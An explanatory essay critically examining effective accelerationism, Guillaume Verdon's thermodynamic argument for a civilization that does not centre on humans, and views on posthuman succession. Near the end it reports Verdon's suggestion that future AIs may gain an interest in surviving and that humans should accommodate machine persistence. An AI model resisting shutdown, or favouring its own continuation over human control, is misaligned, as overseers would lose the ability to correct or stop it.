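# Effective accelerationists on human primacy and the posthuman future

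## What is effective accelerationism, and who speaks for it?

Effective accelerationism (usually shortened to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence, and oppose most attempts to regulate or pause it. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who at first wrote only as "Beff Jezos". Many people in the technology industry like technology and dislike regulation, but Verdon's measure of progress is more unusual. He judges a civilization by the energy it captures and the intelligence it runs, and thinks human pleasure and pain are too narrow a standard. Arguments about e/acc therefore tend to become arguments about whether humans should stay at the center of the future.

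The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and part of it focuses on the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) calls the name "a jab against EA". Verdon said much the same to the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold in July 2026. He associates EA with hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count, though he admitted to Hsu that he didn't know whether all effective altruists hold it. E/accs call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

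The other half of the name comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who describes capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and has no need to keep humans in charge. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), the essay that most later debate goes back to, credits Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon told Hsu "I'm Landian" in that sense. He also uses "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a belief that helps to make itself true. He differs from Land mostly in mood and practical conclusions. Land describes a process that happens to people, while Verdon adds a foundation in physics, promises longer and better lives, and advises people to start companies, build and stay optimistic. Land has expressed support for e/acc. Other accelerationists are scornful, and Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism*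 (2023) dismisses it as a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". That description seems too simple for Verdon, whose views about machines and humans few ordinary free-marketeers would accept, but it probably fits many of the people who put "e/acc" in their profiles.

### From a newsletter to Forbes

Four people writing as @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle published the earliest known e/acc text, a newsletter, in May 2022. Verdon told Hsu that it grew out of a long conversation on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. Jezos announced the movement in a tweet the same month, and has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". In replies that The New Atlantis collected, several users asked what e/acc was, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

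Jezos and bayeslord published the *Notes* on July 10, 2022. Verdon was founding a company at the time and used his last two weeks of vacation to "try my hand at philosophy". He now calls the result "a proper manifesto", but the two men introduced it as "quickly put together point-form notes", which is a fair description. They argue from the physics of how living matter uses energy that civilization should expand and grow more intelligent, in whatever material it can.

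OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave these ideas a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at first, many of them AI technologists. E/acc gave a label to those in the industry who found this timid. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles in 2023. That October Andreessen published his own "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

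None of these admirers had publicly named the man behind the account. Emily Baker-White (2023) identified him as Guillaume Verdon in *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, published in Forbes on December 1. A voice analysis by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification. Baker-White also reported that Andreessen had called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", that Tan had called him "brother", and that several dozen other prominent figures in Silicon Valley had begun aligning themselves with e/acc. Before the end of the month, Verdon gave a long interview under his own name to the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

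### Verdon's day job

Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University and the University of Waterloo. He worked on black holes and information theory before moving to quantum computing, where he helped create TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for machine learning on quantum computers. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduces him as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, the company's laboratory for long-shot projects. Verdon took up his pseudonym in those years. He told Hsu that he felt watched at Google and wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his status. He picked a play on "Jeff Bezos" so that people would guess he worked at Amazon.

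In 2022 Verdon and Trevor McCourt founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI. An ordinary chip uses energy to force every bit to be firmly 0 or 1. Extropic's chips use bits that fluctuate between the two with a controllable probability. Many AI methods draw random samples from a probability distribution, so inherently random hardware might do this with much less energy. In the interview with Hsu, Verdon puts the potential gain at 10,000 times more intelligence per watt.

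Verdon's philosophy closely fits his product. He says that a civilization's total intelligence is its power in watts multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and he calls that total "the ultimate good". Extropic sells improvements in the second factor. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the equation is only a slogan. Verdon also predicts that today's AI boom will level off, because people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power the current chips, and that "physics-based" computing will drive the next boom. He wants a kind of Second Amendment for AI hardware and thinks no regulation of AI is best for now, and both positions suit a chip startup.

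He admits the bias ("Obviously, I'm biased here") but says his philosophy came before his financial interest. By his account, he gave up a secure career in quantum computing because his philosophy led him to believe that efficient AI would matter more. That may well be true, and a financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check his claims about energy against those of people without a financial stake.

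### Where the movement stands in 2026

Several technology figures greeted Donald Trump's 2024 election victory as a win for acceleration, including Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, who used the phrase "effective accelerationism". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later concluded that they were wrong. Verdon, however, told Hsu that he is aligned with the administration and that its AI policy has been good so far. He said "we won" about the campaign against over-regulation, then added "at least for now" and wondered whether the pendulum was swinging back.

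In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the system that has emerged as licensing in practice. Although effective accelerationists oppose licensing, Verdon, speaking at about the time of the withdrawal, mostly drew the lesson that Anthropic had concentrated too much power in one model and so had lost control of it.

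The administration does share e/acc's hostility to effective altruism. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, notes that Trump attacked effective altruists by name in September 2026. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes a post from the same week by an X account linked to the Department of War, with a picture of Trump and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". But people can oppose effective altruism without agreeing with Verdon about energy or posthuman life, and neither episode is evidence that anyone in government holds his philosophy. It is also hard to tell how much he influenced the administration's policy, since industry lobbying and rivalry with China could have produced a similar one without him.

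The label seems to have faded since 2024, and people use it less on X. Verdon remains the movement's main spokesman while running Extropic. He told Hsu that he wants to debate doomers in person and is preparing more formal papers with researchers from neuroscientist Karl Friston's circle.

### Whose words count

E/acc has no membership and no official doctrine. Studio Dirt reports that it presents itself as leaderless, and an informal Twitter poll cited by The New Atlantis found its supporters split about evenly between left and right. Claims about what "e/acc believes" therefore nearly always describe the views of a particular person. On the most contentious point, Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes* says that only "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" consider themselves post-humanists. Andreessen's endorsement doesn't mean that he accepts Verdon's physics, or that Verdon agrees with everything in Andreessen's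 manifesto.

Verdon's own posts need to be read with particular care, because he told Hsu that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". He said Twitter's ranking promoted posts that drew furious disagreement as much as those that drew agreement, so opinion on any question drifted toward two extremes. Worry about AI was already one extreme in the Bay Area, so he decided to take the opposite one, even if his real opinion lay somewhere in between. He also said that careful posts took a long time to write and few people read them, whereas he could send out a hundred blunt ones in a day. In 2023 he had told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral.

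On this account, a Jezos tweet is decent evidence of what Verdon wanted to spread and what his followers absorbed, but weak evidence of what he believes. Essays and long interviews are better evidence of his beliefs, though they aren't neutral either. The character also signed the *Notes*, and Verdon told Hsu's colleague that he wants to start "converting people in the real world". The explanation is also convenient for Verdon, since he can blame any embarrassing post on the character.

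The best test of whether he holds a view is probably whether he has repeated it over time, at length and under his own name. In the *Notes*, he and bayeslord compared human-centered views of intelligence to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Four years later he told Hsu that complaining about his lack of human-centeredness was like yelling at Galileo. His view on this is settled, but his politics have changed more. He says he used to favor pure decentralization and now accepts that some balance is needed, perhaps even some regulation of AI eventually, so a quotation from 2022 may misrepresent his current politics.

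Some of the starkest lines in the interview come from Hsu, a sympathetic host, including the remark that something will have gone very badly wrong if an "ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future. Verdon didn't object, but that is weaker evidence of his view than if he had said it himself.

### Terms

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside, or roughly, how spread out its energy is. When a hot cup of coffee cools, its heat spreads into the air. The total energy stays the same, but less of it can do work, and entropy has increased. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. At a fixed temperature and volume, the standard formula is F = U − TS, where U is the system's internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. Verdon's spoken version, "energy minus entropy", is shorthand that omits the temperature.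 Living things have to keep taking in free energy, as food or sunlight, to stay alive.

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by how much power they use, regardless of who uses it or for what purpose. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 with three types, for civilizations that command power on the scale of a planet, a star and a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later made it continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at about 0.73. Each further increase of 0.1 takes ten times the power.

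Transhumanism is the project of enhancing human beings with technology, such as implants or gene editing. In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord contrast e/acc with transhumanism, saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A mind's substrate is the material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon. A posthuman being would descend from human civilization but no longer be human, and might be biological, digital or a mixture.

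Human primacy is the view that humans should keep the main say over the future and remain its main beneficiaries. One is possible without the other, since machines might run everything for people's benefit, or people might choose a future that serves something else. Hsu put a strong form of the view to Verdon, speaking for someone who doesn't want "this ape body" to stop being the center of decision-making, no matter how much better its replacement may be.

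Succession means that machines or other posthuman beings replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. Humans could survive this and live in a world that others run, as chimpanzees do now. Successionism is the view that succession would be good, or at least acceptable if the successors are worthy. Critics also use the word for people who don't much mind whether succession happens.

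## Does physics give civilization a goal that does not center on humans?

Probably not. Verdon draws on real physics, but it tells us much less about civilizations than he needs. The argument that he and bayeslord made in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is easier to check as a list of steps:

1. When energy flows through matter from outside, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures free energy and keeps its own pattern going. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation".
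2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Life, evolution and intelligence are cases of this process. So are markets, which move resources to the organizations that make the best use of them.
4. Physics is therefore biased toward larger and smarter civilizations.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help it go faster.

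The first four steps are claims about how the world works, and the fifth is advice. Critics often object to the move from description to advice, but the physics already has problems at the second step.

### What Crooks and England showed

The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. Take a process that produces an amount of entropy ΔS, and compare its probability with that of the exact reverse, which would destroy the same amount. With entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, the ratio is

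P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^ΔS

A process that produces 10 units of entropy is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse, and one that produces 20 units is about 485 million times more likely. Everyday events produce vastly more, which is why nobody sees a spilled drink flow back into the glass. *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem* reports laboratory experiments that supported the theorem. Researchers used optical tweezers (laser beams that can hold tiny objects) to pull small RNA molecules open and let them refold, and the work they measured in each direction fitted Crooks's prediction.

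But Crooks's theorem compares a process with its own reverse, and the argument in the *Notes* requires a comparison between different futures. A log can burn or rot, and both processes are enormously more likely than their reverses, so the theorem can't be used to predict which will happen to a particular log, or when. Thermodynamics alone doesn't determine how fast a process happens. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, yet it lasts far longer than a human lifetime.

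England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied similar reasoning to living things. He compared a bacterium in broth becoming two with the absurdly unlikely reverse, in which one of the two turns back into food. The version he published in 2013 contains a simple bound. If g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a copy reverts to its original ingredients, the entropy produced per copy must satisfy

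ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

If copying is 1,000 times faster than reversion, each copy must produce at least about 6.9 units of entropy, the natural logarithm of 1,000. A replicator that produces 7 units satisfies the inequality, and so does one that produces 7 million, but the inequality doesn't imply that the second grows faster. If the second also needs a million times as much food per copy, the first can make a million times as many copies from the same supply.

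Rearranging the bound gives an upper limit on growth, g ≤ δe^ΔS, which may be where the idea that more dissipation wins comes from. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, makes the more careful claim that "higher dissipation allows higher growth rates", which does not mean that dissipation causes growth.

England seems to have been struck most by how little *E. coli* wastes. He calculated that the bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat that its growth rate, internal entropy and durability require. He also found that more durable molecules have to release more heat to copy themselves. A self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA takes tens of millions of years to break down, while RNA takes about four years, so copying DNA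 at the same speed would require 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction supplies.

Even the minimum may not apply to real organisms in the way people usually assume. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that England's δ refers to a copy turning back into exactly its original ingredients. Dying bacteria instead break down into other waste products, at a rate that has no general connection to the physics of copying. Kolchinsky also proves that no replicator can both multiply and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual without violating thermodynamics. Using the death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, gives a minimum of 7.6 units per copy. England estimates that the bacterium really produces 330 billion, so the minimum has no practical effect.

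### From driven atoms to the whole universe

England's later work is closer to what the argument in the *Notes* requires, because it does compare different outcomes. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) drops the assumption of self-replication and proposes that organized structures can emerge and last because forming them reliably absorbs and dissipates extra work. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, explains the resulting equation. The relative likelihood of two outcomes depends on how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system can move back out of it, how much work the system dissipates on the way, and how much that amount varies from one path to another. If the other factors are equal, which is rare, the outcome with more dissipation is likelier.

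Theorists have since tested the idea on very small systems. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) works through the case of an atom with two ground states and finds that, as predicted, the atom settles into the state it reaches by absorbing the most work. *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons* (2023) extends this to cases where a single photon doesn't complete the transition, and describes the result as a "further step" toward a general principle. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some consider England's generalized second law unnecessary, because the traditional treatment of open systems already counts the entropy produced inside a system and the entropy that flows in and out. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) finds that the work term can dominate in driven systems, but still calls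 dissipative adaptation a hypothesis. The idea may well be right for some systems, but the two quantum results are calculations about single atoms, and a law about civilizations would need much more support.

The LessWrong critique gives good examples of what goes wrong at larger scales. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, so the total dissipation is about the same. Mercury has no life, but it takes in and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as Earth because it is closer to the Sun, though smaller. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's assumptions, since England's equation needs an outside source of work and nobody knows of one. And if the goal were to produce entropy, black holes would be the best way to do it. By the critique's estimate, dropping a supply of nutrients into a black hole of realistic size produces more entropy than any number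 of generations of bacteria could by eating it.

Verdon has a reasonable answer to the black hole objection. The *Notes* also describe converting free energy into "utility", and a black hole doesn't build anything with what it absorbs. He told Hsu that he is trying to "generalize Darwinian selection to all of matter", and the weaker claim that things good at getting resources and copying themselves tend to spread is surely true. But that is ordinary natural selection, which depends on the environment and often favors small organisms that use few resources. "Utility" also isn't a thermodynamic quantity, so if the argument relies on it, someone has to define what counts as useful.

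England's equation accounts for kinetics, or how fast things happen, so in principle it answers the objection about rates. In practice, the kinetic terms contain all the chemistry and biology that Verdon hoped to bypass, and nobody can calculate those terms for a planet.

### Counting watts

Verdon prefers to measure whole civilizations on the Kardashev scale, where humanity scores about 0.73. The scale is logarithmic in power use, so doubling ours would add only 0.03.

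A civilization of ten billion people who each use a megawatt would use 10¹⁶ watts in total and score 1.0 on Sagan's formula. Power is the formula's only input, so a civilization whose automated factories and computers used all 10¹⁶ watts would also score 1.0, even if the last human had died centuries earlier.

Verdon accepts this kind of comparison. Hsu described aliens visiting our part of the galaxy and finding a civilization that captures half the energy of its sun, which would put it at about 2.0. He said that maximizing such measures was "quite a different goal than ape happiness", and asked if that was a fair account of what e/accs want. "Yeah, totally," Verdon said, though he soon added that we don't have to leave our brains behind. Under the formula, the presence of humans neither raises nor lowers a civilization's score, so a person whose only goal was a higher score would have no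 reason to prefer the civilization with people in it.

### Energy, persistence or intelligence?

The quantity Verdon wants to maximize has also shifted. The *Notes* say in one place that the universe favors turning free energy into entropy, and in another that civilization should turn it into utility. In the 2026 interview he called free energy capture "a much better metric" than pleasure and pain. He also said he was trying to maximize the "coherence time" of civilization, roughly how long it lasts as an organized whole. Later in the interview, he said the ultimate good was total intelligence, meaning watts multiplied by intelligence per watt.

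These can come apart. The civilizations below are invented, and the units of intelligence are arbitrary.

| Civilization | Power (watts) | Kardashev score | Intelligence per watt | Total intelligence | Years it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁶ | 1.0 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10 thousand |
| B | 10¹⁵ | 0.9 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1 thousand |
| C | 10¹³ | 0.7 | 10 | 10¹⁴ | 100 million |

A has the most power, B has the most intelligence, and C lasts the longest. Even "free energy captured" is ambiguous, because C uses a thousandth of A's power but captures ten times as much energy over its history.

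Verdon would probably say that persistence, energy and intelligence go together in practice. He told Hsu that things which maximize their persistence are "inherently" accumulating free energy, and that a system has to get smarter to predict a more complex environment. His view is most coherent if persistence is the goal and energy and intelligence are the means. He gives the sensible example that an advanced civilization could deflect an asteroid that would wipe out a stagnant one.

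But if persistence is the goal, going as fast as possible is only sometimes the right policy. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year, and so can expect to last about 1,000 years. Advanced AI would cut the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, but rushing it carries a one-time 10% chance of killing everyone. Rushing then gives an expected 9,000 years, far more than if AI were never built. Taking 50 more years to get the one-time risk down to 1% gives about 9,500. These numbers are made up too, and Verdon would dispute them because he thinks central control of AI is the greater danger, but under assumptions like these someone could accept his goal and still want a pause.

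A goal of persistence also has to specify what should persist. Every atom of a civilization could survive while everything we cared about in it disappeared. England dealt with a smaller version of this problem in bacteria. Physics describes only particles moving around, so somebody has to decide which arrangements count as a bacterium before anyone can count copies. Self-replication, he wrote, "is something that happens relative to an observer". The same seems true of a civilization's persistence. We could count any intelligent descendants as a continuation of ours, or only those who are recognizably human. Thermodynamics applies equally well under either definition, so it can't establish that the first, impartial one is correct.

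### Two kinds of free energy

Verdon often supports the link between persistence and energy by citing Karl Friston's "free energy principle," but Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) defines surprisal as the negative logarithm of a state's probability, so unlikely states have high surprisal. A fish out of water, for example, is in a high-surprisal state and will die if it stays there. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal that is easier to compute than surprisal itself.

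Verdon wants civilization to capture as much thermodynamic free energy, which is measured in joules, as possible. In Friston's theory, systems keep a different quantity low, variational free energy, which is a pure number. Verdon probably knows the difference, since he said in the interview only that Friston's account of persistence is "correlated with" capturing and burning more free energy. A good model of the world does help an animal find food, but a correlation doesn't show that Verdon's goal follows from Friston's theory, and this one has exceptions. A dormant spore, for example, stays in its expected states for years while using almost no energy. Verdon's planned papers with members of Friston's circle may supply the missing derivation.

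Friston's principle is also an odd foundation for a movement that welcomes upheaval. Surprisal depends on what kind of thing a system already is, so a system that keeps it low remains that kind of thing. As advice, this sounds quite conservative. Verdon even criticizes doomers for wanting to reduce their uncertainty about the future, which is close to what he says every persisting system does. His best answer is that exploring now prevents worse surprises later. That's plausible, but his disagreement with the doomers is about how much to explore and at what risk.

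### From a trend to a duty

Even if the physics were right, step 5 wouldn't follow, because facts about what happens don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that infant death was natural too. And if people can choose whether to follow the trend, it can't be a law in the way gravity is.

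Verdon's strongest answer is his slogan "accelerate or die", by which he means that whatever you care about will need technology and growth to survive, and that those who refuse them will gradually disappear. This argument avoids the is-ought problem because it starts from something the listener already wants, but that means physics no longer supplies the goal. Someone who wants humans to flourish for a million years can follow the same advice, but will stop wherever acceleration threatens humans.

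He could also say that every ethical theory starts from an unproven premise, and that "pleasure is good" is no easier to prove than "energy capture is good". That's fair, but then he has to argue that energy capture is a more appealing goal than happiness, and he can't claim that thermodynamics gives it special authority.

Verdon tries to show that happiness is a worse starting point than persistence. He told Hsu that pain signals that you might die, and that a break-up hurts because it lowers your chance of passing on your genes. He therefore considers pleasure and pain a "biased and noisy estimator" of persistence, and thinks we would do better to measure persistence directly. In his view, people who pursue pleasure for its own sake end up with slot machines, or drugs and a VR headset.

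Pain may well have evolved for something like this reason, but that doesn't settle why it matters. If pain mattered only as a warning of danger, there would be no point in giving an anesthetic for an operation that was equally safe without one, and hardly anyone believes that. The slot machines are a real problem for people who think pleasure is the only good, but not for a human-centered ethics that also values friendship, freedom or knowledge. Verdon said suffering isn't "an objective thing" in physics, yet one of his own main complaints about the doomers is that their policies would cause a lot of it.

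### What if one replicator wins?

If the universe favors whatever replicates best, a single system could replace everything else with copies of itself. The LessWrong critique notes that nothing guarantees the best replicator would be us rather than a mindless "paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Such an AI might score very well on energy use.

Verdon replies that monopolies are fragile. A system with one central node fails when that node fails, and a uniform population can't adapt when its environment changes. The *Notes* cite a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. More variety means faster adaptation, so Verdon wants many competing AIs controlled by many different parties.

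This is a decent argument against central planning, but selection also uses up the variety that Fisher's theorem relies on. In a population split evenly between two types, with fitness 1 and 2, the variance in fitness is 0.25. Once the fitter type makes up 99% of the population, the variance is about 0.01, and any new variety has to come from a source other than selection. A single dominant replicator might also keep plenty of variety among its own copies, and so avoid the weakness Verdon is counting on.

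He clearly doesn't trust the process alone to prevent this, since he campaigns for open-source AI and a right to own computing power. He described to Hsu a future where a world government and one all-powerful AI control everybody. He expects that future to stifle progress, so it would probably score badly on his own measures. But he didn't base his objection on how much energy it would capture when he said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen."

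## What future do Verdon and Andreessen want for human beings?

Verdon wants intelligence to spread through the universe in whatever form works, and he hopes that humans, mostly in altered forms, will share in this. Andreessen wants far more humans than there are today, with machines working for them. Both men want AI to go faster, which can obscure how different these hopes are.

### The human form in 2022

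In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord gave a practical reason for having no special loyalty to biology. They wrote that to reach the stars, consciousness and intelligence "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates", meaning that minds will have to move from flesh into some other material. They didn't explain why bodies couldn't make the trip, but people need air, food and shielding from radiation, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light years away.

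They also argued that if every species before us had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself", we would never have existed. That gives us a reason to be glad that our ancestors didn't stop evolution, but it doesn't show that our ancestors had one. Even if Neanderthals could have foreseen us, our spaceflight would probably not have made them glad.

Their comparison with geocentrism seems right about intelligence, since human minds are surely a small part of what is possible. But astronomers can check the Earth's position, whereas putting humans first is a choice about what to care about. Parents put their child first even though they know the child isn't the center of the universe.

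### Would the successors feel anything?

A machine might design starships without experiencing anything. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that there is "no need to worry" about zombies of higher intelligence, because they would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" and lose out to conscious rivals. They also suggested that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and layered enough, in "a simple phase transition", like water freezing when it gets cold enough.

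The evolutionary claim matters only if consciousness doesn't appear automatically, since otherwise there would be no advanced zombies to outcompete. Even then, selection acts on what things do, and a zombie in the philosophers' sense does exactly what its conscious twin does, so it would compete equally well. For the claim to work, experience has to make a system more capable in some way that unconscious machinery can't match. Perhaps it does, but chess programs beat every human player and few people think they feel anything. If experience required extra energy, selection might even favor the zombies.

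If the claim is false, people could carry out the program in the *Notes* perfectly and still put out the "light of consciousness" they meant to spread, while civilization's energy use kept climbing. Even if it is true, it guarantees only that the winners in the long run will feel something. Zombies could still displace us before losing to conscious competitors. The conscious winners might also have miserable lives, because pain is a useful warning and competition could preserve it.

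Verdon now treats machine consciousness as more of an open question. He told Hsu that it is close to becoming a serious debate, especially as AI systems gain persistence. He calls himself a materialist and thinks that an accurate enough simulation of a brain would capture the person, though nobody knows how much detail that would take. Simulating every chemical reaction, if that were necessary, would take an enormous amount of computation. He answered "absolutely" when asked whether he would upload himself.

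But a faithful copy of a human brain is the easiest case for machine consciousness. Verdon is most excited about intelligence that works quite differently from ours, such as AI on quantum computers. His argument about brain simulations is little help in judging whether those systems would feel anything.

### What Verdon told Fridman

In December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he worried that AI would replace humans. Verdon answered that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that augmented people and machines "not anchored to anything biological" would coexist. He admitted that "we may dilute ourselves," since many workers might be AIs, but he expected more growth and prosperity overall.

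Fridman then raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon replied that humans do the selecting. People pay to run AIs that are useful to them, so the market selects for helpful AIs, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs. He also thought that humans and AI were a powerful combination, and that it was "not clear" that pure AI would displace it.

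This is a decent answer as long as people are the customers. If AIs come to own companies and buy services from other AIs, their spending will favor whatever is useful to AIs. Verdon also told Fridman that we will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth", so his forecast of coexistence depends on humans plus AI continuing to outgrow AI alone. Chess is not an encouraging precedent, because teams of a person and a computer beat computers alone for some years, but the person now adds little or nothing.

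Still, Verdon spoke much more about human benefit in this interview than he and bayeslord had written in 2022. He said a larger civilization could support more people, and that we owe it to those future humans to build one. He said e/acc and effective altruism both try to ensure that "humanity flourishes", but measure progress differently. Even when he made his comparison with geocentrism, he ended by promising that exploring other kinds of intelligence would benefit "our wellbeing".

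His attitude to his own death may partly explain his calm about the future of the species. "I am for death," he told Fridman, because old people, companies and empires have to make room for new ones. He wants longer lives and bigger brains, but expects "better versions of myself" to come along, perhaps as "genetic forks, or other". Many people accept their own death this way but would still be horrified if their grandchildren had no successors.

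Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a starker post by Jezos, who wrote that rivals are building "an artificial god in the human image" while e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon had told Fridman that the movement deliberately blurs jokes and seriousness, including when it talks of thermodynamics as a god, but the post fits his longer statements about the human form.

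Other e/acc writing puts people closer to the center. Fridman read out four goals from a Substack post called "What the F* is e/acc?" One was to "increase human flourishing" through population and economic growth, and another was to let humanity spread beyond the Earth. Bayeslord's view is less clear. The essay he co-wrote names only Beff as a post-humanist, so he may not have counted himself as one.

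Verdon encourages people to make their own versions of e/acc. The best known is d/acc, by Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Verdon described d/acc to Fridman as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z, Verdon and Buterin debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

### Four paths

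Verdon gave a more detailed account in July 2026, when Hsu asked him about people who want humans to stay at the center of decision-making. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution gave us a bias toward our own genes and ideas. He then asked such people to look at the competition from outside and see every tribe and life form as a competitor made of the same rare and precious kind of matter.

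He thinks any lineage faces a trade-off. If it stays the same while its environment changes, it dies out. If it changes fast, it survives but loses "mutual information" with what it used to be. Mutual information is a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, so Verdon means that our descendants would resemble us less and less. He described four ways this could go:

1. Humans stay as they are, gradually become less fit, and die out.
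2. Humans remain biological but change their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI.
3. Humans merge with machines, through anything from wearable devices to brain implants.
4. Purely synthetic beings live independently of humans, perhaps on computers orbiting the Sun.

Verdon expects all four to happen and said he is "at peace" with that, because nobody has the power to stop it.

The list is less neutral than it looks. The first path combines keeping human bodies with making no further progress, but people could keep roughly their present bodies while improving their medicine, defenses and machines. Verdon might put these people on the third path, since he says we are already hybrids with our phones. But the third path would then include both ordinary people with good tools and minds with hardly anything human left in them, and the difference matters a great deal to those who want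 humans in charge.

Verdon also pointed out that evolution would keep changing us even if we shut down every machine, and he asked what it would then mean to preserve what exists now. That's a fair question for anyone who wants to freeze the human genome, but most people who want humans to stay in charge would probably be content with descendants who change slowly and by their own choice.

His fatalism conflicts with the rest of the interview. He told Hsu's colleague that the world is "way more steerable than you think" and that he personally wants to steer policy, culture and technology. If that's true, people can also influence how common each path becomes. All four paths could exist both in a solar system with 50 billion humans and a few synthetic minds and in one with trillions of synthetic minds and a single human village, but those futures are very different.

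Verdon wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other. He thinks biology is "totally underexplored", since a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts and leading AI models need vastly more. To settle Mars, he would rather redesign human genes for its conditions than let millions of people be born there and mostly suffer and die until natural selection had adapted humans to the planet. He wants everyone to own a personal AI that learns continually and works as "an extension of themselves".

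He also wants alignment to run in both directions. AI researchers usually use the word to mean that machines should do what humans want, but Verdon would also like human culture to adjust to the "persistence of machines." Today's AIs, he said, are closer to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes, and they have little interest in surviving. If they acquire such an interest, people who threaten to unplug them or bomb data centers could bring about the war they fear. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but adjusting in this way would mean giving up some human control over whether a machine keeps running.

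Verdon says more about improving biology and sharing power than he did in 2022, and less about leaving the body behind. Some of this may be a friendlier presentation for long interviews, but his underlying position looks the same. He still wants a morality that is neutral about substrate, and humans get a place in his future by keeping up. He told Hsu, "If you believe in the biological substrate, then accelerate it."

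### Fifty billion people

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) adopted Land's idea of the "techno-capital machine", in which technology and markets keep driving each other's growth. He listed both Land and @BasedBeffJezos among his "patron saints". Unlike Land, he wrote that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "serves us".

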